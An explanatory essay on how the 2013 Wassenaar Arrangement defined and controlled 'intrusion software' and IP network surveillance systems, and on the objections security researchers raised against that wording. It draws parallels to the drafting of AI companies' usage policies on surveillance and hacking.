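# Defining prohibited surveillance technology without banning legitimate work: the Wassenaar intrusion-software control and AI usage policies

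## Background: export controls, spyware and AI usage policies

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that restrict exports of weapons and "dual-use items" (goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military or abusive uses) on shared lists. In December 2013 the group added the tools behind "intrusion software", its term for programs that slip past a device's defenses and then take data or change how the device behaves, to slow the sale of spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers and companies objected that the wording also covered their own work, and the United States brought a revised version into force only in March 2022.

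Companies that sell access to AI models now face much the same drafting task. Their usage policies, which set the terms on which customers may use a model, forbid spying on people and breaking into computers. But many of their customers are security professionals, whose daily work can look a lot like both.

### From a Wassenaar list to a national law

States coordinate export controls because, when only one country controls an item, buyers often get it from a supplier elsewhere. The Wassenaar members coordinate loosely. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, their representatives meet in Vienna, an annual plenary makes decisions by consensus, and each state applies the lists through its own legislation. Each state also decides for itself whether to allow a given sale. Members report certain transfers and refusals to one another every six months, but no member can block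 another's exports, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

The World Trade Organization describes Wassenaar decisions as "politically binding". A state that agrees to a new control-list entry has made a promise to other governments, but exporters have no new duty until that state changes its own rules. This can take a while. On 14 September 2026, for example, the European Commission announced an update that brought the EU's dual-use list into line with decisions made in 2025 by Wassenaar and two similar groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). National officials also have to interpret the wording they adopt, so the same entry can cover more in one country than in another. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*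 calls this interpretation "crucial".

### How a license requirement works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. Howard University's *Export Controls Decision Tree* (2026) is a flow chart of the questions an exporter works through: whether the regulations apply to the item, whether it is on the control list, whether the destination triggers a license requirement, and whether an exception removes that requirement. If a license is required and no exception applies, the exporter has to apply for one.

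Each entry on the list has a code. In 4D004, which covers software for building and running intrusion tools, the 4 stands for computers, the D for software, and the final digits mark it as a national-security control. Each entry also lists the reasons for control, and each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. An X where the destination country's row meets the column means the exporter needs a license.

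BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* includes a worked sample with an invented entry. An exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The item is subject to national-security and anti-terrorism controls, and the Country Chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism. One X is enough to require a license unless an exception applies. An exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit, so it does not cover this item. The exporter has one more exception to check before applying for a license.

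A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item under stated conditions without applying for a license. Under BIS's *License Exceptions* rules, the exporter judges whether the conditions hold and, by using the exception, certifies that they do. BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice. Exceptions let drafters write a broad control that has a fairly narrow effect, but a person doing harmless work must then find the right exception, read it correctly and bear the risk of being wrong.

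When an exporter applies for a license, BIS can refer the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS has nine days to decide or take the next step, and a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disputes between departments must be resolved within 90 days of the application's registration, unless a dispute goes to the President, who has no deadline. Requests for more information can pause these deadlines. These periods are too long for a company in the middle of a break-in, which has to respond within hours.

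Export controls depend on the buyer and the intended use as well as the item and the country. BIS can refuse a license even for a product that is not on the control list, if the buyer is known to work on weapons proliferation or the product is intended for military use. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face special restrictions. In 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems for exporting software and hardware to parties on that list.

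According to BIS's *Penalties*, a criminal violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting, and other businesses then break the law if they take part in an export with that person. Penalties totaled about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. A company that is unsure whether an entry covers its product therefore has good reason to assume that it does.

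### Code and conversation as exports

The definition of an export in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers much more than shipping goods. It includes sending software abroad by any means, and releasing source code or "technology", roughly the know-how for making or using an item, to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS calls such a release a "deemed export". An engineer in Boston who talks a French colleague in the same room through building a controlled tool has, in law, exported that know-how to France.

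According to BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance, the rule does not apply to colleagues who have become US citizens or permanent residents. For other colleagues, the license requirement depends on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it covers only know-how and source code that would need a license if sent to that country. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4% of all license applications to BIS. A security team with members from five countries and a shared chat channel could run into the rule several times a day if its subject matter were on the list.

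Published material is outside the regulations, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Anyone may post unclassified software or know-how on the open internet, or present it at a public conference, without an export license. Results of fundamental research are also outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them, but not once they decide to keep them proprietary. These rules fit security work awkwardly because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw will usually tell the software's maker privately first, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn of it. If the researcher intends to publish afterwards, the research exclusion may well apply. A firm that gives the details to one paying client and never publishes them cannot rely on the exclusion, even if the client only wants to protect itself.

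### Vulnerabilities, exploits and spyware

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of the flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, or has had no time to repair it, security people call it a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to act.

Defenders use exploits too. In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires people to break into it and report how they did so. In incident response, specialists work out how real attackers got in, what they took and how to remove them. Responders often copy the attackers' code, take it apart and share it with colleagues elsewhere. Commercial spyware is software that a private company sells, mainly to governments, for secretly reading a person's phone or computer. Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group,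 is probably the best-known example.

The same exploit can be used for all of these purposes. Suppose a messaging app mishandles a certain kind of image file, so that a specially built picture makes the phone run whatever code the sender has hidden in it. A bank hires a testing firm, and the tester sends the picture to one of the bank's own phones. The hidden code runs, and the tester opens a single harmless file as proof. The bank gets a report, and the app's maker learns of the flaw and releases a fix.

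Suppose that a spyware company found the flaw first. Its customer, a police agency, sends the same picture to a journalist. The hidden code runs exactly as it did at the bank, but this time it fetches a second program, which copies the journalist's messages and turns on the microphone for the next four months. The spyware company tells nobody about the flaw, because a repair would stop its product from working.

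The two pictures could be identical byte for byte. Neither would show that the bank agreed to the break-in, that the journalist did not, or that the tester stopped after one file and reported the flaw. The second program hides itself and keeps sending data out, which is stronger evidence of spying. That evidence is still imperfect, because some clients pay testers to imitate a patient, hidden intruder, and those testers write programs that do the same things.

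If the journalist becomes suspicious and takes the phone to a forensic laboratory, the analysts there will extract the picture, run it and perhaps send a copy to a colleague abroad. They do this to expose the spying, but the picture is a working exploit.

The owner of a device can authorize a security test that the person using the device has not consented to. A bank can authorize a test of a phone it owns, for example, but the employee who carries the phone may never have agreed to let a stranger read private messages on it. A rule that mentions only the owner's authorization or only the user's consent will give odd results in such cases.

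### AI usage policies

A usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, is part of the contract between an AI company and the people and businesses that use its models. It lists what customers may not do with the models. No legislature votes on the policy, and a customer who breaks it normally risks losing the service, though the same conduct may also be a crime.

AI companies enforce their usage policies in several layers. They train their models to refuse some requests. Automatic filters scan what users type and what the model produces, and block some of it. Staff or software also look for patterns across an account's activity, and the company can warn, restrict or ban the account holder. Some companies run verified-access programs, which relax some of the blocks after the company checks who a user is or what the work is for.

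A licensing officer has a named buyer, a declared use, other departments to consult and some weeks to think, while an AI company's filter has a stretch of text and perhaps a second. If a user writes "I am testing my own company's phones", the claim may be true, but the AI company generally has no way to check it.

An export control applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign national, so an overbroad entry doesn't affect purely domestic work. An overbroad clause in a usage policy affects every customer, including testers who work only in the AI company's home country. But the company can correct a bad clause on its own, while a Wassenaar member needs the agreement of the 41 other members to change the control list.

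### The drafting problem

Spyware companies and security professionals both find flaws, write exploits, get past defenses and run code on someone's device. A definition based on these techniques therefore tends to cover security testers, incident responders and forensic analysts as well as spyware companies, a problem lawyers call over-inclusion. Describing the forbidden technique more exactly leads to under-inclusion, because a spyware company can change its method slightly to fall outside the definition.

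Older controls on eavesdropping equipment avoided this problem with a test of main use. BIS withholds nearly all license exceptions from items "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. That works tolerably for hidden microphones, which have few legitimate uses, but exploits have many. BIS justified its 2021 cybersecurity rule by saying that the tools "could be used for surveillance, espionage" or disruption, which is true of practically every tool a penetration tester owns. One question in BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) concerns software under entry 4D004 "whether characterized as a 'pen testing' tool, or not", so a seller's label evidently does not determine whether a program is controlled.

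The Wassenaar Arrangement has long described itself as an agreement that "does not impede bona fide civil transactions". Whether that holds for a given control-list entry depends on how people outside the negotiations read it, whatever the drafters intended. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) emphasizes that companies, regulators, other states and academics all read control lists differently. If a definition is unclear, a cautious company lawyer worried about penalties will read it broadly and tell the researchers to stop, while a spyware vendor's lawyer will look for the narrowest reading the wording allows. A vague definition can therefore block legitimate research while failing to restrict spyware vendors.

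## Writing the definition: the 2013 Wassenaar control

The intrusion-software control began with reports that Western companies had helped repressive governments spy on their own citizens. After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, investigators traced surveillance products from North America and Europe to security agencies in countries including Bahrain and Muammar Gaddafi's Libya (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). The Wall Street Journal publicized the trade in 2011 with its "Surveillance Catalog", a collection of the companies' marketing material.

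### From the Arab Spring to the Vienna meeting

Amesys, a French company, supplied Gaddafi's government with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic. Area, an Italian company, contracted to build a monitoring center for Syria. The British firm Gamma International sold FinFisher, a set of products for secretly taking over phones and computers, and drew up proposals for security agencies in Egypt and Turkmenistan. FinFisher allegedly reached about 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015).

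Export law barely covered these products. Privacy International's *HM Revenue & Customs must now investigate Gamma International* describes a letter in which the group told the British government that surveillance technology could harm oppressed populations as much as guns and bombs. Britain controlled no surveillance products when the group wrote the letter. In 2012 it reportedly began to require an export license for FinFisher, but only because the product used encryption, which was already on the control list. A harmless program with the same encryption could have needed a license too.

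The Wassenaar lists were an obvious place to fill the gap. About:intel's *Discussion Prompt* explains that they already included some equipment for police and intelligence agencies, and that members had recently added devices for intercepting mobile phone traffic. Campaigners pressed for more controls for about two years. According to a Privacy International account republished by the free-expression network IFEX (2013), they drew on leaked company documents from WikiLeaks, reporting by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, technical research by the Canadian spyware research group Citizen Lab, and pressure from the Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

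France and Britain, whose companies had attracted much of the criticism, each submitted a proposal. France's covered systems that monitor internet traffic in bulk, and Britain's covered "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". In security jargon, an advanced persistent threat is a skilled intruder who stays inside a network for a long time.

The controls had other motives besides human rights. Government sources traced the network-surveillance proposal to the discovery that European firms had supplied Gaddafi, according to WTTL's *More Export Rule Changes Planned after Transfers Completed* (2013), a report in a Washington trade newsletter. The sources denied any link to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying earlier that year. But IFEX also cited a Financial Times report that Western intelligence agencies feared other states would use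 traffic-inspection systems for espionage or to thwart cyberattacks. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, found it unusual that the Europeans seemed at least as keen on the controls as the United States, because they normally let Washington lead.

Whatever their motives, the negotiators had to work through a list of goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement justified the additions on the general ground that such tools may harm "international and regional security and stability", and none of the new entries mentions repression or human rights. Privacy International points out that a control list must specify each item clearly and objectively. The drafters therefore had to describe the tools, and left licensing officers to judge the buyers.

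The members adopted both proposals at their annual plenary on 3 and 4 December 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists the new surveillance entries in the same table as amendments on oscilloscopes, lasers and navigation instruments. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that there had been no extensive public discussion beforehand. A senior Microsoft official reportedly e-mailed the White House on 5 December to ask whether the rules would restrict internet service providers. Microsoft was told to read the text, which was not yet public when the official wrote.

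### The definition of intrusion software

Many entries on the control list set numerical thresholds. Under the 2013 changes, for example, a computer needed a license if its performance exceeded 8.0 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed that an exporter can work out from the computer's specifications. Spyware has no equivalent measure, so the drafters described what the software does and what its makers designed it to do.

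The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015) contains the 2013 wording. To count as intrusion software, a program must be "specially designed or modified" to do at least one of two things:

- avoid detection by "monitoring tools"
- defeat the "protective countermeasures" of a computer or other network-capable device

The program must also have at least one of two effects:

- it extracts data or information from the device, or modifies system or user data
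- it modifies "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run

The technical notes explain that monitoring tools watch what is happening on a device, and give examples such as antivirus products, firewalls and systems that detect intrusions. A program that checks which antivirus product is running and disguises itself accordingly would meet this part of the definition.

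Protective countermeasures are techniques "designed to ensure the safe execution of code", and the list gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention marks parts of a device's memory as data, so the processor will not run code stored there. Address Space Layout Randomisation loads the pieces of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker cannot easily find them. Sandboxing confines a program to an area from which it cannot reach the rest of the device.

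Intrusion software has the data effect when it copies a journalist's messages or changes a file. The execution-path effect changes which instructions a program runs. A program normally follows its own instructions in the order its developers set, but an attacker who exploits a flaw can make it jump to instructions the attacker has supplied. For example, a messaging app leaves its standard execution path when it opens a malicious picture and runs the code hidden inside it.

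Since each half of the definition contains an "or", four combinations qualify. One is spyware that hides from antivirus software and copies messages. Another is an exploit that gets around memory protections and runs outside code, even if it never accesses anyone's data. Security researchers write small exploits of this kind, called proofs of concept, to show a software maker that a flaw is real.

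The definition does not depend on who runs the software, whether the device's owner agreed, or what happens to any data it collects. The picture the testing firm sent to the bank's own phone therefore meets it, as does the identical picture the police agency sent to the journalist.

Some spying, however, involves no intrusion software. A police agency that tricks a journalist into revealing a password can log in and read the journalist's email. The control also largely excludes tools that guess passwords by trying huge numbers of them and tools for examining seized phones, according to *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, an analysis by the researcher Collin Anderson published by the digital-rights group Access.

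### The exclusions

The drafters knew that ordinary software could fit their description, because they added a note that excludes three groups of products.

The first group consists of hypervisors, debuggers and software reverse-engineering tools, all of which security researchers use every day. A hypervisor runs one or more simulated computers inside a real one. A debugger lets a programmer stop a running program, inspect it and change what it does next, so it alters execution paths by design. Reverse-engineering tools help an analyst figure out how a finished program works without its original code.

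The note also excludes digital rights management software, which stops people from copying films, games or books without permission. Such software often resists inspection by the device's owner.

The remaining exclusion is for software that manufacturers, administrators or users install "for the purposes of asset tracking or recovery". A program that reports the location of a stolen laptop may need to hide from the thief. This exclusion is the only part of the definition that depends on who installs the software and why. Anderson sees little risk of spyware companies relabeling their products as tracking tools. Tracking implies that whoever does it owns the device or has legitimate access to it, so the software should not need to evade antivirus products.

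The note does not mention penetration-testing tools. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* says it is unclear why the experts excluded debuggers but not security research products, which officials involved in the drafting had told the group they never meant to control. One possible explanation is that a spyware company could easily have claimed a general exclusion for "security testing". Another is that the drafters thought the structure of the control made an exclusion unnecessary.

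### Controlling the tools around the spyware

Intrusion software is a defined term, but it is not itself a controlled item. The definition sits among the definitions at the back of the list. The entries that actually trigger a license requirement are in the chapter on computers, and they cover things that have a particular relationship to intrusion software:

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
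| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same four functions |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology (know-how) for developing intrusion software |

Two general entries extend the control. Entry 4.D.1.a covers software for developing or producing the items in 4.A.5 and 4.D.4, and 4.E.1.a covers the technology for developing, producing or using them.

An exporter therefore has to ask whether some program meets the definition of intrusion software and, if so, whether the item for export is specially designed to work with that program in one of the listed ways. A spyware implant, the part that ends up on the victim's phone, normally meets the definition but is not a controlled item. The console an officer uses to control the implant needs a license because it is specially designed to work with the implant in one of those ways.

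The control does not cover the implant, although the implant does the spying. Privacy International reports two reasons that the British officials responsible gave for this. Researchers and antivirus companies constantly send each other samples of malicious software, often across borders, and a control on intrusion software itself would have required licenses for those exports. It might also have required a license from anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone. Under the 2013 control, the forensic laboratory in the earlier example can send the spyware picture to a colleague abroad, because the picture is only intrusion software.

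The structure also suits the way companies sell government spyware. An implant is of little use to a police force that cannot deliver it, control it and collect the data it gathers. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, spoke to experts involved in the negotiations and observed that building the systems to do this takes considerable labor and extensive software. The experts said they wanted to curb the trade in large commercial systems such as FinFisher, not the circulation of malware or exploits among researchers.

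Among other safeguards, the drafters relied on the phrase "specially designed", which ties an item to a controlled purpose. Officials told Privacy International that an item would not be controlled merely because it could be useful for intrusion. They concluded that zero-day exploits, vulnerability reports and software for unlocking iPhones would not require licensing. The phrase is a weak safeguard on its own, however, because most countries did not define it. The United States did, and its definition covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function.

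Two general notes also limit the whole dual-use list. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, as well as software that anyone can buy at retail without restriction and install without substantial help from the supplier. The General Technology Note exempts know-how in the public domain, basic scientific research, and the minimum information that a patent application requires.

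The drafters' account of their intentions comes mostly from conversations after the text was public, when researchers were already worried. But the wording partly supports it, since there is little reason to leave the implant uncontrolled except to let people handle it freely. Britain also had a commercial interest in avoiding harm to security firms. According to Privacy International, it was spending £860 million over five years to promote its cybersecurity industry.

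The technology entry, 4.E.1.c, differs because it applies directly to know-how for developing intrusion software, rather than to a console or delivery system. An antivirus analyst could freely send a working exploit abroad, but might need a license to send an unpublished explanation of how to write one. Privacy International, which opposed controlling exploits, acknowledged that even an exploit of the kind used in FinFisher might fall under this entry.

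Anderson proposed reading 4.E.1.c narrowly, so that officials would use it mainly to control the consulting that vendors provide before or during an installation. In 2010, for example, Gamma and a partner company agreed to install a FinFisher system in Oman, with 45 billable days of network analysis, documentation, installation and training. That would have been a sensible target, but the entry is not limited to vendors or paid consulting, and many of the researchers' later objections concerned this breadth.

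### The companion entry on network surveillance

The French proposal became entry 5.A.1.j, which covers "IP network communications surveillance systems". IP, the Internet Protocol, is the standard devices use to send data across the internet. These systems sit inside a network and sift the traffic that passes through it, rather than breaking into phones.

A product falls under the entry only if it does everything on a list. On a "carrier class" network, such as a country's main internet lines, it must:

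- analyze traffic at the application layer, where the content of e-mails, calls and web pages is found
- extract selected content and metadata (information about a communication, such as its sender and time)
- index what it has extracted

It must also be specially designed to do both of the following:

- search the results using "hard selectors", meaning details that relate to an individual, such as a name, phone number or group affiliation
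- map the relationships of a person or group

A system that meets only four of these five conditions needs no license under the entry. A note also excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing a network's quality of service.

The relationship-mapping requirement excludes the most products. Anderson reviewed sales brochures and manuals and concluded that Amesys's Eagle and a dozen or so similar systems could meet all the conditions. Equipment from Blue Coat and Sandvine, which inspects traffic but does not map relationships, would not. Governments that restrict free expression had bought much of the equipment in this wider group, and its export had repeatedly caused controversy.

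Vendors could also divide the functions between products. The planned monitoring center in Syria used traffic-inspection devices from Qosmos, a storage system from Utimaco, and analysis software from Area, MCR Studio. Only MCR Studio was likely to be controlled, and Anderson was not sure that the entry would have applied to the installation without it. Utimaco's storage system could export its data to a separate commercial program that mapped relationships, so a customer could have assembled the full set of functions from individually exempt parts.

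Campaigners warned in IFEX that the entry was too narrow and could miss some of the most worrying systems. Industry had much less to complain about. BIS later estimated that only five or six systems would need a license. The Microsoft official had worried about ordinary internet companies, but the entry required relationship mapping and excluded marketing and network management. Export lawyer Clif Burns (2013) flagged one serious ambiguity in the term "carrier class", which each country would probably define for itself.

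The type of product mattered too. A national monitoring system is expensive, takes a team to install and has few buyers other than governments and telecommunications companies. Students don't write them to demonstrate flaws. Intrusion software ranges from short test programs to commercial spyware suites, and the definition fits both. Companies could also easily show that a product was outside the monitoring entry by finding one missing function, because the entry required every function on its list. The intrusion-software definition listed alternatives, so a researcher had to rule out every combination.

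### FinFisher and Metasploit under both entries

FinFisher was the drafters' main target, so it is a fair test of whether the control works as they intended. Its central program, FinSpy, runs on the victim's device, evades antivirus products and copies data. FinSpy meets the definition of intrusion software and is therefore not a controlled item.

In Anderson's analysis, the control does cover the products around the spyware. FinSpy Agent, the console an officer uses to create and manage infections, falls under 4.D.4, as does FinSpy Master, the server that collects the stolen data. So does FinFly Web, which builds fake websites that trick people into installing the spyware. FinFly ISP, a device that sits inside an internet provider's network and inserts FinSpy into files as customers download them, falls under 4.A.5.

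The General Software Note does not exempt FinFisher, whose sales did not resemble retail sale without restriction. The company said that it sold only to governments, charged at least €1,170 for each target device, and offered support contracts costing up to hundreds of thousands of euros or dollars.

The network-surveillance entry does not apply to FinFisher. FinFly ISP comes closest because it works inside a provider's network, but it is built to deliver spyware and does not index traffic or map people's relationships.

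Metasploit is a widely used penetration-testing tool, available as free, open-source software. A tester chooses an exploit, attaches code to run if it succeeds, sends both to the target and then controls the compromised machine remotely. Some of the resulting programs defeat memory protections and run outside instructions, so they are intrusion software. Metasploit generates, delivers and communicates with these programs. Judged only by its functions, it matches entry 4.D.4 about as well as FinFisher's products do.

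Anderson places Metasploit outside the control under the General Software Note because anyone can download it. He also argues that testing tools differ from FinFisher because they have legitimate uses in strengthening security, and he advises officials to look at a product's marketing, customers and links to particular spyware. That is sound advice, but most of those factors are not in the control's text. The code can overlap too, since FinFisher built one of its tools, FinTrack, on BackTrack, an open-source security-testing package.

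| Product | Intrusion-software entries | Network-surveillance entry |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy, on the victim's device | Meets the definition, but no license needed | Does not apply |
| FinSpy Agent, FinSpy Master, FinFly Web | License needed (4.D.4) | Does not apply |
| FinFly ISP | License needed (4.A.5) | Does not apply |
| Metasploit, open-source version | Matches 4.D.4, but exempt as public software | Does not apply |
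| Penetration-testing tool sold only to vetted customers | License probably needed (4.D.4) | Does not apply |
| Amesys Eagle | Does not apply | License needed (5.A.1.j) |

Vetting customers is common, and some companies sell their testing tools only to security professionals so that criminals cannot easily buy them. The retail exemption may not apply to these tools because they are not on sale to everyone without restriction. In iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, Tom Cross, a security company's chief technology officer, said that British guidance explicitly controlled testing tools that did not count as mass-market software.

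The spyware program BlackShades sold openly for $40, and attackers linked to governments used it against dissidents. In Anderson's reading, the retail exemption covered it. A vendor that sold to anyone could thus avoid the control, while a company that screened its customers to prevent abuse might need a license.

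## Testing the definition against legitimate work: the objections of researchers and industry

Security researchers began testing the 2013 wording against their own work soon after it became public. The exercise was mostly hypothetical until the control took effect in the European Union at the beginning of 2015, when a researcher there who misread it could break the law. American researchers faced the same wording that summer, when BIS asked for comments on a proposed US version.

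The objections vary a lot in strength because meeting the definition of intrusion software was not enough to require a license. The control entries also had to cover the tool or know-how, and neither general exemption could apply. Critics sometimes showed that their work met one of these conditions and assumed it met the others.

### Programs that change other programs

The most detailed technical critique came from Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and several co-authors. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) argued that the control's drafters had mistaken common engineering techniques for signs of an attack. In October 2014, an expanded version by Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) proposed a replacement definition.

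One of their objections is to the phrase "standard execution path". The definition treats a change to that path as a mark of intrusion, but many programs have no fixed path. By 2014 the Firefox browser had more than ten thousand add-ons, which mix outside instructions into the browser's own. Apache, the software behind roughly 40% of websites, accepts extensions in a similar way.

Programmers also use a technique called hooking, in which one program intercepts another's function and runs different code in its place. If a factory depends on an old program that its maker no longer repairs, an engineer can hook a faulty function so that calls to it go to a corrected version. Microsoft's Detours library does this by rewriting the function in the computer's memory. Developers use Detours to find bugs and repair software, and malware writers use it to attach their own code to other people's programs.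 BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, also installed itself by changing the path Windows normally followed.

None of these examples is enough by itself, because intrusion software must also be specially designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures, and an ordinary browser add-on does neither. Anderson put BlackIce and antivirus products outside the definition, but BlackIce's author, Rob Graham, described the 2013 change as "nearly outlawing security research", a remark that the security consultant James Gannon quoted in May 2015. Graham greatly exaggerated, if only because researchers could still publish their work without a license.

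The word "defeat" causes more trouble. Address Space Layout Randomisation hides where a program's pieces sit in memory. Operators of servers that must never stop often repair a program while it is running, which engineers call hot-patching. The patching tool has to scan the memory to find the pieces, so it recovers exactly the information that the randomisation hides. It then changes the program's path so that the new code runs. Under a literal reading, the tool meets both halves of the definition.

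Jailbreaking raises the same problem. A jailbreak removes the manufacturer's restrictions from a phone, usually because the owner wants it, and must break out of the phone's sandbox to do so. Bratus and colleagues describe an iPhone jailbreak that used a browser exploit, so the owner only had to visit a web page. This is technically an attack on the phone, and the definition has no exception for owners who attack their own phones.

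Defenders of the control answered that it covered only items "specially designed" for intrusion. A hot-patching tool exists to repair software, and it navigates randomized memory only as a step in the repair. That reading is reasonable, and a licensing officer would probably accept it, but an engineer could not be sure because most countries had not defined "specially designed."

The exclusions helped less than they seemed to. Bratus and colleagues pointed out that the drafters wrote the definition in terms of basic operations but excluded whole products, such as debuggers. One part of a debugger diverts the running program. If a developer shares that part without the user interface, a judge might well decide that it is not a debugger. Much of the progress in debugging happens in such parts.

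### Tools that write exploits

The drafters controlled the tools around an exploit so that researchers could exchange the exploit itself. Bratus and colleagues agreed with the aim but thought the approach relied on an outdated view of how researchers work. Researchers now learn most from one another's tools and recipes for finding flaws and building exploits, which the entries covered.

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it misbehave. Early fuzzers only reported crashes, more than anyone could investigate, and experts had to work out by hand which ones an attacker could use. Newer tools try to write a working exploit for each flaw, a method called automatic exploit generation. If the exploit works, the flaw is certainly dangerous and the developers know to fix it first. But if the tool's exploits get past memory protections, it plainly "generates"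 intrusion software.

Another example involves return-oriented programming (ROP), an attack that strings together snippets of code already in the target and so gets past defenses that block foreign code. Software makers at first designed defenses on the assumption that attackers would have to find the snippets by hand. Researchers then built ROP compilers, which found and assembled the snippets automatically and gave software makers a realistic way to test their defenses. An unpublished ROP compiler clearly falls under entry 4.D.4.

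Bratus and colleagues also doubted that anyone could draw the line between an exploit and a tool. Programmers routinely move work out of individual programs and into shared libraries, templates and generators. A researcher might write an exploit by hand, turn it into a template for similar flaws, and later add the template to a program that fills it in automatically. The hand-written exploit can be exported without a license and the finished generator cannot, but the text does not mark the point between them at which the license requirement begins. Just Security raised a simpler version of the problem. A rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a machine, needs code to install it, and it is hard to see why that code should need a license when the rootkit does not.

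In March 2015, Anderson replied that real products were easy to tell apart. FinFisher's console, for instance, works only with FinFisher's spyware. He counted fuzzers and IDA Pro, a leading reverse-engineering program, among the debuggers that the definition excludes. He considered jailbreaking software and Metasploit exempt because anyone could get them.

Four months later, in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, Anderson and five civil-society groups (2015) pointed out a gap in part of this reply. The exclusion for debuggers applies only to the definition of intrusion software, which itself needs no license, and not to the controlled items. Immunity Debugger could therefore fall under 4.D.4 as a tool for generating intrusion software, because its maker advertised it as a "powerful new way to write exploits".

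That left public availability as the main protection for research tools. This protection is strong for open-source software, which governments could hardly control in practice, as Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains. British officials told Privacy International that almost all testing software was open source or sold without restriction. But the objection still applies to tools that companies keep private, sell only to vetted professionals, or write for a single job.

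### A proposed replacement: exfiltration software

Bratus and colleagues wanted governments to control spyware, but they proposed targeting "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software. They defined it as software that sends data it did not create off a device without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the device. They reasoned that nobody can spy on a device remotely without receiving data from it, however the software got there. FinSpy would meet this definition, but hooking libraries, fuzzers and ROP compilers would not.

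They then tested their own wording, which the Wassenaar drafters had not done in public. They considered shopping sites that recognize returning customers, targeted advertising, phone apps that ask before using the camera, and whistleblowers who copy files they are allowed to open. They concluded that all of these would remain permitted.

The proposal has problems of its own. A company that sold exploits to FinFisher would need no license, because an exploit need not send any data. An abusive husband who set up his wife's phone could count as its administrator and give permission on her behalf. The new definition would also describe the spyware itself, and if governments controlled the spyware directly, a laboratory would need a license to send a sample of FinSpy to a foreign colleague, a requirement the 2013 drafters had taken care to avoid.

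### Explaining a flaw to someone abroad

The objection that held up best concerns entry 4.E.1.c, on technology for developing intrusion software. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in a messaging app made by a company in Brazil. She sends the company a small exploit and three pages explaining how it gets past the phone's memory protections. The exploit needs no license, but the three pages probably do, because they are unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software. She could avoid the requirement by posting everything online, but attackers would then learn of the flaw before the company had fixed it.

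Privacy International, which had campaigned for the control, conceded much of this in a July 2015 comment to BIS. It noted that the entry covers only know-how "required" for developing intrusion software, which leaves out finding a flaw or testing what happens when someone triggers it. But it accepted that a person who drew up a plan for an exploit and sent it to a foreign company would need a license, as would a firm that taught foreigners to write such exploits for a fee. It also acknowledged that the exemption for published work often does not help, because much research never becomes public.

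A bare report that an app crashes when it opens a certain file is therefore outside the entry. But software makers want to know whether a crash is dangerous, and proving that it is requires building an exploit. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software in 2014, nobody knew whether attackers could use it to steal a server's private keys. The internet company Cloudflare set a public challenge to find out, and researchers and companies together established that attackers could. Their exchanges were public and so exempt. Anderson and the five groups noted that researchers often do the same kind of work in private, where the exemption may not apply.

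The entry was also a poor way to catch the sellers it was aimed at. A broker who sells a flaw typically hands over source code and an explanatory document, and a researcher who reports the same flaw to Microsoft sends much the same package. E-mails leaked in July 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, included its dealings with two exploit sellers, VUPEN and Netragard. Anderson and the five groups compared the sellers' material with published reports of critical flaws and found no substantial difference. The buyer and the contract distinguished a sale from a report, and the entry mentions neither.

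Officials had said that proofs of concept could be exported freely. According to the same comment, this made controlling the accompanying know-how nearly pointless, because a skilled buyer can learn the technique from the proof of concept and replace its harmless final step with one that installs spyware. So the entry could stop the German researcher from explaining her work to the Brazilian company while a spyware vendor worked out the method from the proof of concept alone.

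Anderson's March 2015 analysis was calmer. He did not think the definition covered the market in exploits and flaws at all, and he noted that the technology entry covers only "development", while most such entries also cover production and use. British licensing officials had told Privacy International that their main aim was not to restrict exploits, private reports of flaws, training, fuzzers, commercial testing tools or conference talks.

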